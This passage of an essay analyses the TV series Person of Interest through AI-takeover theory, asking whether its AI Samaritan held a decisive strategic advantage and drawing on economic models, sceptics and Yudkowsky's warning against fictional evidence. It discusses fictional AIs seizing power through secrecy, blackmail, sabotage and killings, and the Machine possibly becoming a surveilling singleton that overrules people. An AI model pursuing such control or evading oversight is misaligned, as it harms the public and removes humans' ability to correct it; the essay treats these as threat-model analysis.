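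RAND's Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, modelled when an early lead fades and when it feeds on itself. The simplest version follows two leads, one in the quality of AI and one in how widely the economy uses it. Each would normally fade as rivals catch up. But wider use teaches the developers how to improve the AI, and better AI encourages wider use. When there is plenty of hardware, the leads keep growing if

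β × ρ > λ₁ × λ₂

Here β is how strongly use improves quality, ρ is how strongly quality increases use, and λ₁ and λ₂ are the rates at which the two leads would fade by themselves. If both fade at 20% a year, λ₁λ₂ is 0.04. The leads then disappear if β and ρ are both 0.1, since βρ is only 0.01, but grow if both are 0.3, since βρ is 0.09.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of a fuller model with randomly chosen settings. In about a fifth of them, the two sides converged. In about half, the leader was at least 100 times as rich as the follower within 20 years. These figures depend on which settings the model allowed, so they aren't estimates of how likely either outcome is. In 96% of the hundredfold cases, better AI directly sped up its own further improvement, but the setting that controls this effect produced it in five eighths of its allowed range.

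Sytsma had the follower fight back once the leader was five times as rich, by restricting the leader's access to chips and slowing its research. The strongest version of this policy prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of cases where AI did not speed up its own improvement, but in only 12% where it did. Samaritan used data to find recruits and recruits to get more data, which looks like the kind of loop that a determined government could still have broken after a year.

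### The sceptics

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree that AI will transform society and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they disagree that a superintelligence would easily overcome any obstacle. They expect the pace of change to depend on how fast people and organisations adapt. AI may find new drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years, and somebody has to redesign them before patients benefit. An earlier essay by two of the three, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, compares AI with electricity and the internet and rejects treating it as a separate species.

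On this view, the least believable part of Samaritan's rise is how little the institutions around it resist. A secret program gets the nation's data, and the police act on its conclusions from the first day. Real agencies guard their powers and often take years to adopt a new computer system.

This objection is strongest for actions that need open cooperation, such as approving a medicine, and weaker for blackmail and sabotage, which need no one's permission. Samaritan mostly acts without permission, though it still needs the government's data. Kapoor and colleagues recommend that a society prepare for such a system by making itself harder to damage. They call this kind of resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

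### Samaritan at three dates

When Samaritan comes online in April 2014, it can already have people killed, but it is a long way from being able to take over the world. It depends on data feeds that it has only just received and that one senator can cut off. The Machine is still at large and has the same data. Samaritan also can't recognise seven of its enemies, because of Root's seven servers inside one of its own data centres.

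Samaritan's best claim to a decisive strategic advantage comes a year later, during the attack on the power grid in "YHWH". The Machine has been compressed to fit in a briefcase, Control has disappeared, and nobody in authority stops Samaritan from blacking out large parts of the country. In an operation called the Correction, it also has New York's two main crime bosses shot. After that, until Finch rebuilds the Machine, no known power is both aware of Samaritan and able to resist it.

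Samaritan could beat its only known rival AI and still be unable to rule the world. Whether it held a decisive strategic advantage depends largely on why it stays hidden. Samaritan behaves as if it needs secrecy, although Greer says that real control is invisible, which would make secrecy a preference, like that of Bostrom's imagined singleton that people barely notice. Samaritan has Greer leave Garrison alive when the senator becomes troublesome, and it disguises a detective's murder as a heart attack. If exposure would have led Congress to cut off the feeds and the police to stop cooperating, Samaritan could rule only people who didn't know about it. The show never tests this, because the public doesn't find out while Samaritan is fully working.

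Samaritan's reliance on human agents is weaker evidence that it lacked a decisive strategic advantage. In KatjaGrace's reading group, one member cited Cortés and Pizarro as examples of such an advantage, since each conquered an empire with a few hundred men. Others objected that many local rebels had joined the Spanish. Kokotajlo answered that an AI would have helpers too, and that it might advise one side in a human war and somehow be in charge when the war was over. Many of Samaritan's helpers, like the rebels, don't understand what they are helping, but Samaritan can rely on the people it has misled only until someone tells them the truth.

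In November 2015, just before the virus is released, Samaritan has more hardware and more data than ever. The vaccination program will soon give it everyone's DNA, which it plans to use to decide who may live, and Greer warns Finch of a coming project called the Great Filter. But the Machine is running again, and a virus that can destroy Samaritan has been on a military base all along. Very few of Samaritan's backups are out of the virus's reach.

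Samaritan's defeat doesn't by itself prove that it never held a decisive strategic advantage. As Kokotajlo notes in his review of his own argument, someone with such an advantage might try to take over and fail through bad luck. Finch did need luck, since every stage of his long plan had to work. But a secure ruler of the world would not be vulnerable to one lucky fugitive, and Samaritan was vulnerable for as long as the virus existed.

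Samaritan probably never held a decisive strategic advantage, although it came close in May 2015 and might have gained one by finding the virus and making more backups. For most of the war, it had what the researcher Kaj Sotala calls a *major strategic advantage*, which is enough to threaten human society with catastrophe but not necessarily enough to take control of the world.

### Tens of billions of defeats

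The gloomiest forecast by characters in the show comes from the episode "ShotSeeker". Finch and Root put small copies of the two systems on a laptop inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks all signals, and let them fight. Samaritan wins tens of billions of times, and the Machine never does.

Statisticians have a simple way to judge a result like this. If the Machine's true chance of winning one fight is p, its chance of losing n independent fights in a row is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that would still produce such a run at least 5% of the time is roughly

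p = 3 / n

For 10 billion fights, that puts the Machine's chance of winning at no more than 3 in 10 billion. On the Elo scale that Kokotajlo borrowed, each factor of ten in the odds is worth 400 points, so Samaritan would be at least 3,800 points ahead. Kokotajlo guessed that Germany in 1939 was only 400 points ahead of the whole world in 1910.

Yet a copy of the Machine beats a copy of Samaritan on the satellite a few episodes later. The calculation isn't wrong, but it applies only to the fight on the laptop, and that fight left out nearly everything that decided the war:

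- Neither copy had people to help it. Root, Reese and Shaw could not carry the Machine out of the cage or alter a server.
- The Machine had no time to prepare and nowhere to hide.
- There was no third weapon like ICE-9, which could hurt both sides.
- Both copies ran on the same small computer. This should have helped the Machine, since Samaritan had no data centres, and makes its record look even worse.
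- The copies may not have been accurate. Finch and Root presumably grew their Samaritan from malware they had caught two episodes earlier.

The satellite fight also began differently, with Samaritan's copy still starting up. The Machine in the cage may have kept the limits Finch had given it, in which case his tests partly measured the effect of those limits.

Running the simulation more often can't correct for any of this. If there is a 1% chance that the simulation left out something that would make the real war an even fight, the Machine's overall chance of winning is at least 0.5%, about 17 million times the limit of 3 in 10 billion. After the first few thousand simulated fights, Finch would have learned much more by changing the conditions than by running another billion.

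The Machine uses a forecast more sensibly in "If-Then-Else". It picks a plan with about a 2% chance of getting the team out of the stock exchange alive, because every other plan it has had time to consider has lower odds. It reasons the same way about the satellite in "return 0", because refusing to fight would leave Samaritan's copy free to return.

### The world without the Machine

In ".exe" the Machine shows Finch how it thinks the world would look if he had never built it. Some things are better, as Ingram and Carter are alive and Carter is a police lieutenant. Finch is still in business with Ingram, but he has never met Grace and feels lost. Reese comes home in time to save Jessica, the woman he loved, from her husband, but she later leaves Reese and he kills himself. Shaw still kills people for the government. Root works for Greer and Samaritan, and when Garrison starts asking what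 Samaritan is for, Greer sends her to kill him.

That last scene is the best evidence in the series that Samaritan could have gained a decisive advantage. Samaritan puts up with Garrison's doubts in the main story but no longer has to in the simulated world, which suggests that it has stopped depending on him. A decisive advantage is relative to the opposition, so it makes sense that removing the Machine would be enough to give Samaritan one.

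However, the forecast doesn't account for why the government cancelled Claypool's Samaritan in 2005. The government knew that the Machine would work. Without the Machine, it would presumably have kept paying Claypool, whose design could take orders. Samaritan might then have belonged to the NSA, and Greer might never have got access to it. Some powerful system would probably have appeared anyway, but it is much less certain that Greer would have controlled it.

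The Machine also has a reason to present the case as it does, since Finch is hesitating over the virus and it wants to help him decide. It is unlikely to be lying to save itself, because the virus will kill it. But nobody in the story can check a forecast about a world that never existed, so Finch has to decide partly on trust.

### Does the Machine end as a singleton?

When the Machine telephones Shaw at the end of "return 0", it is the only known superintelligence. That is not enough to make it a singleton, which must be able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the main features of its world. The ending therefore may not be what *The polarity problem* calls a unipolar outcome, in which a single AI holds the power.

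The Machine has little more than its core code, a subway station full of second-hand computers and some loyal friends. It doesn't set taxes or command an army. Governments go on as before, and nothing in the last scene suggests that the Machine could stop a company from training a new Samaritan.

The Machine could become a singleton later. It might grow much faster than it did the first time, because it would have no rival and fewer of Finch's limits than in 2005. It would not have to rule openly. One member of KatjaGrace's group described an AI that lets human life continue as normal and steps in only to prevent existential catastrophes, such as the rise of a hostile superintelligence. The Machine would probably find this role tempting, given what Samaritan did. But it would need to watch everyone to spot every new AI project, and to stop those projects it would have to overrule people who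 had not yet hurt anybody. It would face choices similar to the one over Congressman McCourt for as long as people build computers.

### What fiction can and can't be evidence for

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky warned about this kind of discussion in a 2007 essay, *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*. He had noticed that debates about AI often began with *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. People reason from such films as if the events had happened somewhere and might happen again, even though hardly anyone believes the films are prophecies. An author chose those events, usually because they made a good story. A forecaster has to spread probability over many possible futures, while a storyteller picks one and adds details, each of which makes the whole less likely to come true.

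*Person of Interest* is more careful about technology than most television, but the warning still applies fully. The team survives a plan with a 2% chance partly because the series needed most of its cast for later episodes, and the writers had reason to choose a risky plan because a safe one would have been dull. Long shots therefore succeed far more often on television than their stated odds imply, so the Machine's victory is no reason to expect a well-behaved AI to beat a ruthless one. Samaritan's easy capture of the US government is equally poor evidence that a real system could do the same.

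A story can still be useful as a worked example. Bostrom's definition is hard to apply to Samaritan, which can black out a country but may not survive being exposed in the press. Applying it requires deciding whether an advantage counts if it depends on secrecy, or if its holder has overlooked a fatal weakness. A story can also raise practical questions, such as whether officials could cut off an AI system that their own agencies had come to rely on. The answer depends on contracts, backups and chains of command, which people can study even if the plot is implausible.

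*AI 2027* is also a story, but it gives dates for its events, so its forecasters could compare the scenario with new evidence and change their forecasts, as they did in November 2026. Nolan and Plageman never gave odds for their ending, so there is no forecast to check against later events.
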